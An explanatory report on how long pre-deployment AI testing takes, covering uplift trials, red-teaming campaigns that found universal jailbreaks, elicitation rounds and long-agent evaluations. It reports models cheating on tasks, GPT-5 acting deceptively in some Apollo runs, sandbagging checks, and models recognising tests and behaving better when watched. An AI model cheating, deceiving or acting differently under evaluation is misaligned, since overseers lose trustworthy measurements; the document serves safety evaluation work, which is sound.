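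If a trial finds that a model helps novices a great deal, the finding stays useful after newer models are released, since they will probably help at least as much. A finding of little help is out of date once newer models replace the ones tested. Active Site found little help, so by December 2026 its result is weak evidence about current models. Active Site calls the trial a snapshot of mid-2025 and intends to repeat it.

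The internet group's 6.6% rate should stay accurate for longer. Before the trial, experts disagreed widely about how far novices could get without AI. Researchers can now plan later trials around a measured rate. The rate will also change as AI becomes harder to separate from ordinary search, but more slowly than the models improve.

The METR essay proposes a schedule for the kind of periodic trials that the Frontier Model Forum suggested. Independent teams would either run a trial of several models about every six months or recruit participants continuously as new models appear. Adding a model to a trial adds little expense once the participants have been recruited. Developers would rely on benchmarks between trials and use the trials to check whether people still interpret the benchmarks correctly.

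This would make trials more regular, but results would still arrive late for some models. Suppose trials start every six months and last eight weeks, and a developer releases a model just after one has started. The next trial starts about six months later and takes another eight weeks, so people use the model for about eight months before the result arrives. According to the essay, such a delay is acceptable only where misuse in the meantime is unlikely and the developer can still tighten the safeguards afterwards. A developer can no longer do that once anyone can download the model, so a trial of such a model has to finish before the release.

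## How long does expert red-teaming need, and what does a short campaign miss?

Expert red-teaming can produce a result much sooner than a human uplift trial, because a specialist sometimes finds a serious flaw in a model's safeguards within hours. A full campaign can still take weeks, because the developer has to fix each flaw and the specialists then have to test the fix. A campaign of a few days will probably catch the flaws that are easy to find, but it can miss harder ones and end before anyone has tested the fixes.

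Most published campaigns look for jailbreaks, which are ways to make a model do something its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak works on most or all of the forbidden requests in an area such as cyber security. Assessors worry about it more than a single-task jailbreak because an attacker doesn't need a new one for each step of an attack.

### The stages of a campaign

Recruitment can start long before the model is ready. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen's compilation of public statements, reports that OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 about seven months before its release. Experts then need contracts and, for some work on weapons, security clearances. A new clearance can take months, so a team in a hurry has to use people who already hold one. Vetting also limits how much testing gets done. In Anthropic's private 2026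 competition to break Fable 5's safeguards, checks on participants reduced the number of attempts.

The specialists then have to learn the system. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company helped teams from the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to do this. Anthropic gave them documents on the safeguards, a list of known weaknesses, early prototypes, and versions of the model with different levels of protection. At critical times the teams were in contact every day.

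Some of this knowledge carries over to the next model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) notes that OpenAI's private red-teaming firms had worked on several launches and knew the company's policies and safeguards. But a new kind of product makes part of it obsolete. UK AISI, for example, had to adapt its methods substantially to test Fable 5 on long tasks.

Many specialists can explore a system for flaws at once. Someone then has to confirm each flaw by reproducing it and judging how serious it is, which can be harder than finding it. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI at first thought that attackers couldn't use them, but further analysis led to a working attack that succeeded about half the time. If CAISI had run out of time after its first judgement, it would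 have reported the flaws as harmless.

| Stage | Has to wait for | Can overlap with |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing specialists | the threat model | training of the model |
| Contracts and clearances | the choice of specialists | training of the model |
| Learning the system | documents and a working version | other specialists' learning |
| Exploring | learning | other specialists' exploring |
| Confirming a flaw | its discovery | the search for other flaws |
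| Repairing the flaw | confirmation | other repairs and searches |
| Retesting | the repair | retests of other repairs |

### The mathematics of discovery

Suppose one specialist finds serious flaws at an average rate of r per day. Divide t days into m short slices. The chance of a discovery in any one slice is about rt/m, so the chance of finding nothing in all of them is (1 − rt/m)^m. As the slices get shorter, this approaches

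P(no flaw found) = exp(−rt)

The table gives this chance for campaigns of 3, 8 and 20 days by a single specialist.

| Average rate of discovery | 3 days | 8 days | 20 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One flaw a day | 5% | 0.03% | under 0.001% |
| One in 5 days | 55% | 20% | 2% |
| One in 20 days | 86% | 67% | 37% |
| One in 100 days | 97% | 92% | 82% |

A three-day campaign is therefore good at catching flaws that take a day to find and poor at catching harder ones. Nobody knows the discovery rate r in advance, but a campaign that finds nothing puts an upper bound on it. Setting exp(−rt) to 0.05 gives rt ≈ 3, which is the rule of three with days in place of trials. The 95% upper bound on r is one flaw per day after three clean days, one every 2.7 days after eight, and one every 6.7 days after 20. Even after 20 clean days, there could still be a flaw that an equally skilled attacker would find in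 about a week.

### Why adding experts helps less than it seems

If k specialists work independently, the exponent becomes −rkt, and four people can do 20 expert-days of searching in one working week. This assumes that everyone is productive from the first morning. If each specialist needs L days to learn the system, the chance of finding nothing is

exp(−rk(t − L)), for t greater than L

Suppose each specialist needs two days to learn the system and then finds a particular flaw once every five days on average. Three specialists working for three days have three productive days in total and miss the flaw 55% of the time. One specialist working for nine days costs about the same, but has seven productive days and misses it 25% of the time. Nine specialists hired for a single day would spend all of it reading the documents.

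Specialists also tend to find the same flaws. Suppose a system has two easy flaws, each found about once per expert-day, and eight hard ones, each found about once every 50 expert-days. The first discovery comes after about half a day on average. Twenty expert-days uncover an average of 4.6 of the ten flaws, and doubling the effort to 40 raises that only to 6.4. If the specialists don't share their results, in the first 20 expert-days they will find the easy flaws about 40 times in total and the hard ones about three times. Sharing results and repairing the easy flaws early avoids much of this duplicated effort.

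The formula also fails if the whole team has the same blind spot. Let q be the chance that a flaw is of a kind nobody on the team would think to look for. The chance of missing it is then

q + (1 − q) × exp(−rkt)

With q = 0.3 and r = 0.2, five specialists working for eight days miss the flaw 30% of the time, but the simple formula gives 0.03%. Adding people may reduce q only if their backgrounds differ from the team's. Limited coverage has a similar effect. The AI Security Institute has noted that red-teaming often covers fewer areas than automated tests and usually tries each scenario only once.

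### How long the first serious flaw took

The table lists campaigns with a published length and result. The figures come from UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, a VentureBeat article on ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's account of testing GPT-5.5, and Anthropic's account of testing Fable 5.

| Testers and target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, biology safeguards of an unnamed model, 2024–25 | 10 minutes | Universal jailbreak, using a publicly known flaw |
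| UK AISI, biology safeguards of a model released six months later | Over 7 hours | New universal jailbreak |
| FAR.AI, ChatGPT Agent, July 2025 | 40 hours | Three partial vulnerabilities |
| UK AISI, cyber safeguards of GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 6 hours | Universal jailbreak |
| UK AISI, cyber safeguards of Fable 5, June 2026 | A few hours | Jailbreak for single questions |
| The same campaign | About two more days | Some multi-step tasks, but not reliably whole ones |
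| 10a Labs, safeguards very similar to Fable 5's | About 20 hours | No jailbreak |

The time needed to find a first serious flaw in the best-defended systems has probably grown from minutes to hours, and perhaps days. The clearest evidence comes from the two biology tests, between which the effort required rose about fortyfold in six months. But each test recorded only one success. If discovery times follow the model above, one success after 7 hours gives a 95% confidence interval for the average time of about 2 to 276 hours.

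The later campaigns don't form a consistent series either, because they cover different kinds of misuse and define success differently. UK AISI warned that its times for Fable 5 came from a compressed testing window and an unfamiliar kind of test, so they don't measure the safeguards' relative strength and can't be compared directly with its other results. Progress also differs between kinds of misuse. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a UK AISI researcher, gives times of 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content.

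Skilled people achieved these times with unusual help. For its work with OpenAI, UK AISI could see the private reasoning of the models that monitor users, and OpenAI had switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. UK AISI expects that a novice would need far longer than 7 hours to develop a similar attack.

Anthropic expected Fable 5's cyber safeguards to withstand several days of continuous attack by top specialists. A three-day campaign can barely test that claim, especially if the specialists spend part of it learning the system. miclchen reports that CAISI had one week to test Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, including at least two or three days of red-teaming. That leaves little time to follow up a promising lead in an unfamiliar system.

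Microsoft's AI Red Team spent several weeks testing several GPT-5 checkpoints with more than 70 experts. OpenAI counted over 9,000 hours of work by more than 400 external testers across all its campaigns, according to CyberScoop. That averages about 22 hours each, or roughly three working days. A large total can therefore consist mostly of short efforts, which are good for variety but leave each person little time for a hard problem. An outside security company still reached less favourable conclusions after the release, and attributed the difference to Microsoft and OpenAI having other priorities.

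Testers can also fail to find jailbreaks because of the method they use. Four private firms tested GPT-6 Astra in 2026, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI's automated searches, which had access to the model's private reasoning, found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop cyber attacks. OpenAI did not say how long the firms worked, so we can't use their results to bound r.

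### Repair and retest

Repair times vary from a day to several weeks. Within one business day, OpenAI fixed the two flaws that CAISI had found in ChatGPT Agent. At the slow end, Anthropic restructured its safeguards after government testers found a universal jailbreak, because patching that one jailbreak would have left the underlying weakness in place.

From May to August 2025, UK AISI repeatedly tested a prototype that OpenAI strengthened between rounds. The teams met about once a week, and UK AISI produced more than a dozen detailed reports in roughly three months. Some reports led to changes in the product, and others to changes in how OpenAI enforced its rules or to further training of its classifiers, the smaller AI models that screen requests and answers. UK AISI judged the safeguards substantially stronger by the end. A one-week campaign allows about one round of testing and fixes.

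A short schedule can also leave out the retest. After UK AISI broke GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in six hours, OpenAI made several changes, but the version it then supplied had a configuration problem, so UK AISI could not verify that the final safeguards worked. OpenAI reported that the final safeguards blocked all the verified high-severity jailbreaks from its other external campaigns. That is useful evidence, but it doesn't replace a retest by UK AISI.

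Retesting involves more than repeating the old attack, because a repair may block one version and leave close variants open, or create a new weakness elsewhere. An old attack may also fail only because the specialists haven't adapted it. Trajectory Labs, another firm that tested safeguards like Fable 5's, had a method that worked on an earlier version and needed five days to adapt it to the launch version. If the firm had only rerun the old method, the repair would have looked more effective than it was.

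In a hypothetical schedule, five specialists spend two days learning the system. They then need one day, on average, to find a flaw that turns up once in five expert-days. Confirming the flaw takes another day and repairing it takes five. To show with 95% confidence that no flaw equally easy to find remains, they must test the repaired version for 15 expert-days without finding one, which takes the team three days. The total is 12 working days. A team of ten would need 10 days, because extra specialists speed up only the searching. If the retest turns up another flaw, the original team needs about nine more days to confirm it, repair it and repeat the retest.

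### Do bug bounties and later testing make the campaign unnecessary?

0DIN runs a bug bounty that pays people to report flaws in AI models. It argues that dozens more jailbreaks surface once people around the world can use a model. The company profits from this view, but simple arithmetic supports it. If 10,000 people each spent an hour a day attacking a new model, they would do 1,250 working days of searching every day, more than any campaign before release can match. Even if each were only a hundredth as productive as a specialist who finds one flaw in five days, together they would find two or three flaws a day.

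Fable 5 provides some evidence too. Anthropic says government, private and internal testers spent thousands of hours on the model's safeguards in the weeks before launch, and none found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company released the model on 9 June and that by 12 June the US government had learned that Amazon researchers had a way around the safeguards. The government imposed export controls that led Anthropic to suspend access for everyone.

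How much the testers had missed is disputed. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same software vulnerabilities, and it considers the bypass minor. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic also rejected a separate public claim of a jailbreak shortly after launch. Even so, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks more harmless requests. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and judged both extraordinarily strong. Users regained access to the model on 1 July, 19 days after losing it.

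Bounties can also run before release, but their large totals are hard to interpret. By 5 June, a public bounty on safeguards similar to Fable 5's had received about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic equates to roughly 1,000 hours of effort. Participants found two jailbreaks for single tasks and no universal one. By the rule of three, people like these would find a universal jailbreak at most about once in 333 hours. That bound doesn't apply to specialists with better access. The participants could not automate their attacks or go back a step after the safeguards blocked them, and the average attempt lasted 36 seconds. UK AISI's specialists made progress on multi-step tasks within about three days. Bounties are better for collecting many different ideas, while expert teams are more likely to find flaws that require deep knowledge of the system.

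Testing after release also depends on the finder reporting the flaw and the developer repairing it before someone else uses it. Monitoring helps. Towards the end of UK AISI's work with OpenAI, developing a universal jailbreak triggered so many warnings that a real attacker would probably have lost their account before finishing it. The flaws that a short campaign misses are also harder to find, which lowers their score on a draft severity scale from Anthropic, but only until someone publishes them. For minor or reversible harms, a short campaign followed by quick repairs may be enough. If a flaw could help someone build a weapon, a single use before the repair could do the damage, so specialists have to find it before release.

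## Why does finding out what a model can do take repeated rounds?

A low score may mean that the model lacks an ability, or that something in the test held it back. To find out which, assessors usually have to change the test and run it again. Elicitation is therefore a loop:

1. Run the tests.
2. Read the failed attempts.
3. Decide whether each one reflects inability or a faulty set-up.
4. Change the prompt, tools, scoring or training, and start again.

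Assessors use the failures in one round to decide what to change for the next, so the rounds have to run one after another. The total time is the number of rounds multiplied by the time per round.

*CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* describes an example from December 2025. CORE-Bench tests whether AI agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with the benchmark team's usual scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and feeds the results back to it. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher outside the team, ran the model in Anthropic's Claude Code instead, and it scored 78%. Many of the remaining failures turned out to be grading errors, where the grader had rejected correct answers over tiny rounding differences or because the model had used a valid but unexpected method. The checking took three days, and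 after the team corrected the grades and dropped a task whose data had disappeared from the internet, the score was 95%.

The team could hardly have found these grading errors in advance, because the best agents scored about 20% when it built the benchmark and rarely got far enough to expose them. Assessors therefore can't do some of the debugging until they have the new model.

Step 3 can be a matter of judgement. When METR (2026) compared scaffolds, some failures were easy to classify because the scoring code had rejected correct answers that contained stray spaces. One harder case was a task in which Opus 4.5 could query a function only a limited number of times. It used most of its queries in an automated script that did not print the results. That is a real mistake, but one more line in the prompt might prevent it, and a determined attacker would add that line. Assessors have to run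 another round to find out whether the extra line works.

### Five rounds of three days

Suppose a round takes three days: one to run the tests, one and a half to read the failures, and half a day to make the changes. Five rounds then take 15 days. If k is the number of rounds, c the machine time per round, h the human time, and s how many times faster the machines become, then

T = k × (c/s + h)

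| Change | Days per round | Five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 15 days |
| Machines twice as fast | 2.5 | 12.5 days |
| Machines ten times as fast | 2.1 | 10.5 days |
| Twice as many readers | 2.25 | 11.25 days |
| Machines ten times as fast and twice as many readers | 1.35 | 6.75 days |

Even infinitely fast machines would leave ten days of human work. Doubling the number of readers saves more time than doubling machine speed, if the new readers understand the tests.

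Extra computers can also reduce the number of rounds by letting assessors try several possible fixes at once. But this doesn't help with failures that stay hidden until someone has fixed an earlier one. In the CORE-Bench case, most of the grading errors mattered only once the better scaffold let the model reach the right answers.

AI models can do some of the reading too. To study the behaviour of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic ran 20 auditing agents in parallel, gave their combined findings to a model that chose 20 new lines of investigation, and repeated this about 50 times. At three days a round, 50 rounds would take five months. Under time pressure, Anthropic also used Opus 4.6 to debug the tests it was being assessed with and to analyse the results. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such work to influence its own assessment, but considered the risk small for this model.

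### How much do scores rise?

In July 2025, AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* summarized earlier research as showing that better elicitation can improve a model as much as training it with 5 to 20 times more compute would. The gains measured since then range from almost nothing to more than a doubling. The table includes results from CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and its smallest version, nano. Both SWE-bench tests consist of software engineering tasks, and Codex is OpenAI's coding tool.

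| Model and test | Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, CORE-Bench | Claude Code as scaffold | 42% | 78% |
| Opus 4.5, CORE-Bench | Grading errors corrected | 78% | 95% |
| GPT-5.4, SWE-Bench Pro | Codex as scaffold | 50.5% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5.4 nano, SWE-Bench Pro | Codex as scaffold | 37.4% | 52.1% |
| Opus 4.6, SWE-bench Verified | More detailed prompt | 80.8% | 81.4% |

An experimental scaffold more than doubled Opus 4.6's performance on one of Anthropic's tests of AI research skills. But METR found no significant benefit on its own tasks from running Opus 4.5 in Claude Code or GPT-5 in Codex.

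A change that helps one model can hurt another. The older Opus 4.1 scored almost ten points lower on CORE-Bench with Claude Code than with the standard scaffold. Assessors therefore can't assume the best set-up for the last model will be best for the next.

Testers also usually limit how many tokens (the short pieces of text a model reads and writes) a model can use on a task. A limit that is generous for one kind of task may be much too low for another. In a 2026 UK AISI study reported by The Decoder, raising the limit from one million to ten million tokens increased success on software tasks by about 25%. About 8% of the cyber security tasks needed more than ten million. In separate tests on simulated computer networks, AISI found gains of up to 59% between 10 million and 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off. On METR's own tasks, however, quadrupling Opus 4.5's budget to 32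 million tokens barely changed the result.

### METR's three weeks with GPT-5

METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, six days before OpenAI released the model, according to miclchen. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives the main result as a time horizon of about 2 hours 15 minutes, compared with 1 hour 30 minutes for the earlier model o3. A time horizon of two hours means the model succeeds half the time at tasks that take skilled people two hours. The 95% interval for GPT-5 was wide, from 65 minutes to four and a half hours.

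Much of the work went into checking whether that number was right. METR separated genuine failures from those caused by the set-up. It found that real limits kept GPT-5 from ever completing several tasks, so the test could still detect a better model. An AI monitor read the model's reasoning in 789 runs and found no clear evidence of sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) adds that automated review caught many cases of cheating.

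METR also sent OpenAI a checklist of questions. In its answers, OpenAI said it knew of no elicitation technique that would drastically improve the model's performance. If that is true, outsiders can skip several rounds of searching for one. Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, said in Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* that greater access and better methods had made this evaluation more meaningful than earlier ones.

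The tasks still had faults after three weeks. In November, METR recalculated the results without seven faulty tasks, and GPT-5's time horizon rose by about 28%, to nearly three hours. METR considers this change small relative to the uncertainty. It also warns that looking for faults only in failed runs biases the result upwards.

METR acknowledged that it had no rigorous countermeasures against sandbagging, so a sufficiently capable model could have faked the results, though METR thought GPT-5 was very unlikely to be able to do this. It expected more dangerous models to need much more rigorous tests, perhaps with extra training to draw out hidden abilities. METR also acknowledged that if it had found a serious risk from OpenAI's own use of the model, the best time to act would have passed before METR got access.

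A round of testing can be wasted, as METR's log for a later model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, shows. METR received an early checkpoint on 4 November 2025 and another on 7 November, and learned on 11 November that the second one was final. The next day it learned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that it should ideally repeat its tests. It shared a preliminary report with OpenAI on 14 November. Computers made it possible to repeat the tests this quickly, and METR could still use its manual review of failures from the early checkpoint. But it did not manage to compare scaffolds on exactly the same tasks.

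People also had to read the successful runs. A monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs as possible cheating, and people confirmed that 14 of them were. Counting those 14 as failures lowered the estimated time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes.

By June 2026, cheating affected the results far more. METR (2026) estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if runs with cheating are discarded, and over 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. It notes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Further rounds with clearer instructions and fewer loopholes might therefore narrow the range.

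### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A model that recognises a test might hide a dangerous skill or act more honestly than it would in real use. METR found that GPT-5 sometimes reasoned about being tested and changed its approach as a result. In one run, it correctly identified the METR task it was working on.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5 acted deceptively in about 4% of its test runs. The model showed less awareness of being tested in those runs than in the others, which suggests that awareness made it behave better, though the evidence is only a correlation.

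Assessors can't reliably measure a model's awareness of being tested by counting how often the model mentions it. In three working days of testing, UK AISI found that Opus 4.6 mentioned being in an evaluation in 2.3% of interactions, compared with 11.0% for the older Opus 4.5. But when UK AISI asked the models to judge whether single interactions were tests, Opus 4.6 recognised 45.5% of the tests and Opus 4.5 recognised 12.5%.

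The rule of three shows why this is a problem. Suppose a model misbehaves with probability p when it thinks a situation is real and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises a fraction a of the tests, the assessors see misbehaviour at a rate of only (1 − a)p. After n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on p is therefore

p ≈ 3/(n(1 − a))

If a model behaves well in 300 trials and never recognises that it is being tested, the upper bound on its rate of bad behaviour in real use is 1%. If it recognises 45.5% of the tests, the bound rises to 1.8%, and more trials can bring it back down. If it recognises 99%, the bound is 100%, so the clean record gives no evidence about real use. These are worst-case figures because they assume the model always behaves well when it recognises a test, whereas GPT-5 often went ahead with deceptive actions even after considering that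 it might be in one. But assessors don't know what share of the tests the model recognises. To reduce that share, they have to write more realistic scenarios, check whether the model still recognises them, and try again.

Apollo faced this problem with Opus 4.6. It received an early checkpoint on 24 January 2026 and another on 26 January, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo's preliminary tests found no egregious misalignment, but the model often said it was being tested. Apollo concluded that it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments, which it expected to take significant time. It therefore gave no formal assessment and asked readers not to treat its testing as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

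UK AISI did report findings on the same model, including no sabotage of safety research in its tests, but warned that evaluation awareness complicated the findings. Both choices are reasonable. A narrow result with a clear warning is useful to specialists, but a hurried reader may take it as reassurance. Apollo's refusal avoids that risk but leaves decision-makers with one fewer assessment.

### When to stop

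Assessors have no agreed rule for when to stop. In practice, they often stop because of the release date, which doesn't indicate how much of the model's ability they have missed.

Evaluators could instead stop when further changes no longer raise the score. METR did this with token budgets when it found that quadrupling one made little difference. But a score can level off under one kind of change and jump under another. Before Carlini tried Claude Code, the best score on CORE-Bench with the standard scaffold was 51%, and a team that only adjusted prompts might have concluded that the models could not do better.

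Assessors need another round of elicitation only if it could change their decision. They can stop if the measured score is already above the threshold, or if it would remain below the threshold even after the largest increase that better elicitation might plausibly produce. Suppose the threshold is 80% and better elicitation could multiply the score by up to 1.9, roughly the gain from the new scaffold on CORE-Bench. A score of 40% could then rise only to 76%, so the assessors can stop, but a score of 50% could rise to 95%, so they need another round.

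METR relied on this kind of margin for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It considered even a time horizon of 20 hours too low for the catastrophic risks it was assessing, so its estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes could have been seven times too low without changing the conclusion. The margin has since shrunk. GPT-5.6 Sol's lowest estimate was 11.3 hours, more than half of 20, and the other two were far above it. METR had to use other benchmarks and the long-term trend to conclude that the model could not fully automate AI research. Anthropic had a similar problem with Opus 4.6, which roughly reached the scores Anthropic had set for ruling out its higher threshold for AI research, so it based its decision mainly on staff impressions and a survey of 16 employees. None of them thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher with current or near-future elicitation, although some thought it might with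 sufficiently powerful scaffolding.

A developer can also skip the remaining rounds by assuming that the model has the dangerous ability. OpenAI did this for GPT-5, which it treated as highly capable in biology and chemistry without definitive evidence that the model met the threshold. This saves time on elicitation, but the developer then needs strong safeguards, and someone has to test them.

Too many rounds can lead assessors to overstate a model's ability. If they keep adjusting a set-up on the same tasks that they use for the final score, they may fit it to those tasks. The AI Security Institute avoids this by using one set of tasks for elicitation and another for the final test.

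Any decision to stop testing is provisional, because users keep finding better ways to draw out a model's abilities. *The Elicitation Game* notes that people have sometimes uncovered hidden abilities long after a model's release. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), OpenAI's framework commits the company to watch for new elicitation techniques and reassess its evaluations as needed.

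### Do newer models need fewer rounds?

Stronger models seem to need less help with the basics. Switching to Codex raised GPT-5.4's score on SWE-Bench Pro by about 4 percentage points, compared with 12 to 15 for its smaller versions. The detailed prompt telling Opus 4.6 to use tools more than 100 times and write its own tests first raised its score by less than one point.

Other kinds of elicitation matter more than before. UK AISI found that testing with a fixed token budget underestimates newer models especially, because they can make better use of extra tokens. Newer models may also depend more on their developer's own tools. The CORE-Bench team suspects that Anthropic tuned its 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code, which would explain why Opus 4.5 scored so much higher with it while Opus 4.1 scored lower. Developers can save outside testers some rounds by sharing what they know. For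 example, OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up Codex when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol. However, most of the uncertainty in that evaluation came from how to count the model's cheating, which the guide could not resolve.

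## How long must a test of a long-running agent last?

OpenAI notes in its discussion of safety for long-running models that agents can now act on their own for hours, days or weeks. Extra machines don't shorten a single run, so an assessor who wants to see the second week of a run has to wait through the first. Because agents finish many demanding tasks within a day or two, long waits matter mainly for problems that build up over time.

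### Why one run cannot be split

An agent writes a command, a program carries it out, and the agent reads the result before writing the next command. If the agent is looking for the cause of a software fault, its 40th command depends on the results of the first 39, so a second machine can't start on the 40th until those results are in.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page of regularly updated results, counts work as a long task only if it can't be divided among people working separately. A thousand one-hour math problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one.

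Assessors can save the state of a run (its files, memory and conversation) and start many continuations from that point. This lets them study day six many times, but the agent still has to work through the first five days once. Starting from an artificial history is quicker, but the model might never have reached such a state by itself.

The shortest possible time for a run is

T = N/v + w

Here N is the number of tokens the model must write in sequence, v is the number it writes per second, and w is the time it spends waiting for anything else. With 100 million tokens at 100 per second and no waiting, T is a million seconds, or 11.6 days. A budget of 100 million tokens may run out much sooner if it also counts the text the model reads, because computers can process many of those tokens at once.

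Suppose the model writes those tokens as 20,000 commands, which take an average of 20 seconds each to run. That adds 4.6 days. If the agent also has to wait a full day on seven occasions, for an experiment to finish or a person to approve something, the test takes another week.

| Output speed (tokens per second) | Writing only | With program time | With seven one-day waits too |
|---|---|---|---|
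| 100 | 11.6 days | 16.2 days | 23.2 days |
| 200 | 5.8 days | 10.4 days | 17.4 days |
| 1,000 | 1.2 days | 5.8 days | 12.8 days |
| 10,000 | 0.1 days | 4.7 days | 11.7 days |

The first tenfold increase in speed saves more than ten days, and the second saves only one. To save more time after that, assessors have to cut the waiting. They can have another AI model play the person who gives approval. The model replies in seconds, but it may approve things that a real person would refuse.

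An agent can also hand parts of its work to copies of itself that run in parallel. If the longest chain of dependent steps then contains only 30 million of the 100 million tokens, writing takes 3.5 days at the original speed. How much work the agent can split this way depends on the task, and assessors can't force it to split more without changing the behaviour they want to observe.

Long runs are also more likely to break. METR launches about 1,000 runs for an evaluation, six per task. They should take about a day, but the whole process takes at least one to two weeks, partly because the software that runs the tasks fails or the tasks need fixing. If faults occur at an average rate of λ per day and each one sends the run back to the start, a run that needs L days takes on average

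(exp(λL) − 1)/λ

If a fault occurs once every ten days and forces the run to start over, a one-day run takes 1.05 days on average to finish, and an 11.6-day run takes about 22. Saving the state regularly avoids most of this lost time, if the assessors can restore everything the agent was working with.

### Time horizons measure difficulty

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced METR's time horizon to express what a model can do in human terms. METR first estimates how long each task takes a skilled person. It then fits a curve to the model's results, which can be written as

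P(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b)

P(t) is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. If b = 1, the chance is 80% at t = h/4, so a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours has an 80% horizon of 10 hours.

A model's 50% success rate at its time horizon is an average across tasks, so its chance on any one task may be far from even. On tasks near its horizon of just over two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

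The horizon measures how long a task takes a person, not how long the model works on it. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. At five times human speed, an agent needs eight hours for a task that takes a person a 40-hour week, and 32 hours for a month's work (160 hours). The model can therefore finish a month-long task over a weekend, but the people whose times METR uses for comparison still need the full month.

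### Month-long tasks need month-long baselines

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cyber security to attempt its tasks as quickly as they can. They have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so attempts of four and nine hours give six hours. Because these people are new to the task, METR thinks its figures probably overstate how long an expert would need.

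Hiring more people lets a team run more month-long tasks at once, but each task still takes a month. Suppose a team wants three successful attempts at each of 20 such tasks, and half of all attempts fail after a full month. It needs 120 attempts, or 19,200 hours of skilled work, which costs $1.9 million at an assumed $100 an hour. The work takes six months with 20 professionals working at once, or one month with 120.

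Where METR has no reliable measurement of how long a task takes a person, it uses expert estimates or the times from its own quality checks. This saves the month but makes the result less certain. ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for errors in the human times. If the times are all wrong in the same direction by as much as individuals differ from one another, the horizons shift by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raises the horizons by 28% to 47%.

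The estimated growth rate was much more stable, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. It would be less reliable if METR had used more skilled people for harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check. The uncertainty in the level matters more for a risk assessment, because thresholds are set as levels. If the human times are off by that much, a measured horizon of 20 hours could mean anything from 9 to 46 hours.

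### METR's tasks are running out

In March 2025, the best models had a time horizon of about 50 minutes. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), METR's Ajeya Cotra reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached roughly 12 hours by early 2026, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra explains that the interval is wide because METR had few very long tasks and had often guessed how long they take humans. Cotra counted 19 software tasks longer than eight hours in the set, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time.

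METR had already expanded the set in January, but its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the expanded version as nearly saturated, meaning the best models solve almost everything in it. In May, METR warned on its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

An update published on 20 November 2026 included much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks models can finish doubles every 3.6 months. In January, METR (2026) had calculated a long-run doubling time of about seven months, using models going back to GPT-2.

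At the newer rate, models reach month-long tasks about seven months after reaching week-long ones. If a team spends six months building and timing a new set of tasks, the horizon roughly triples in the meantime. The team therefore has to design tasks well beyond what current models can do, which makes the human baselines take even longer.

The update also includes work that is hard to score automatically. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A time horizon of a work week therefore applies to tasks with checkable answers and is much weaker evidence that a model can do a week of research.

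### A hard test that took days

A test with a clear goal needs no human baseline. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports one in which a model has to break into a simulated company network, called a cyber range, without human help. The institute had left a weak route for models to find in its earlier ranges, but not in Zero Energy, which also has stronger defences.

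| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
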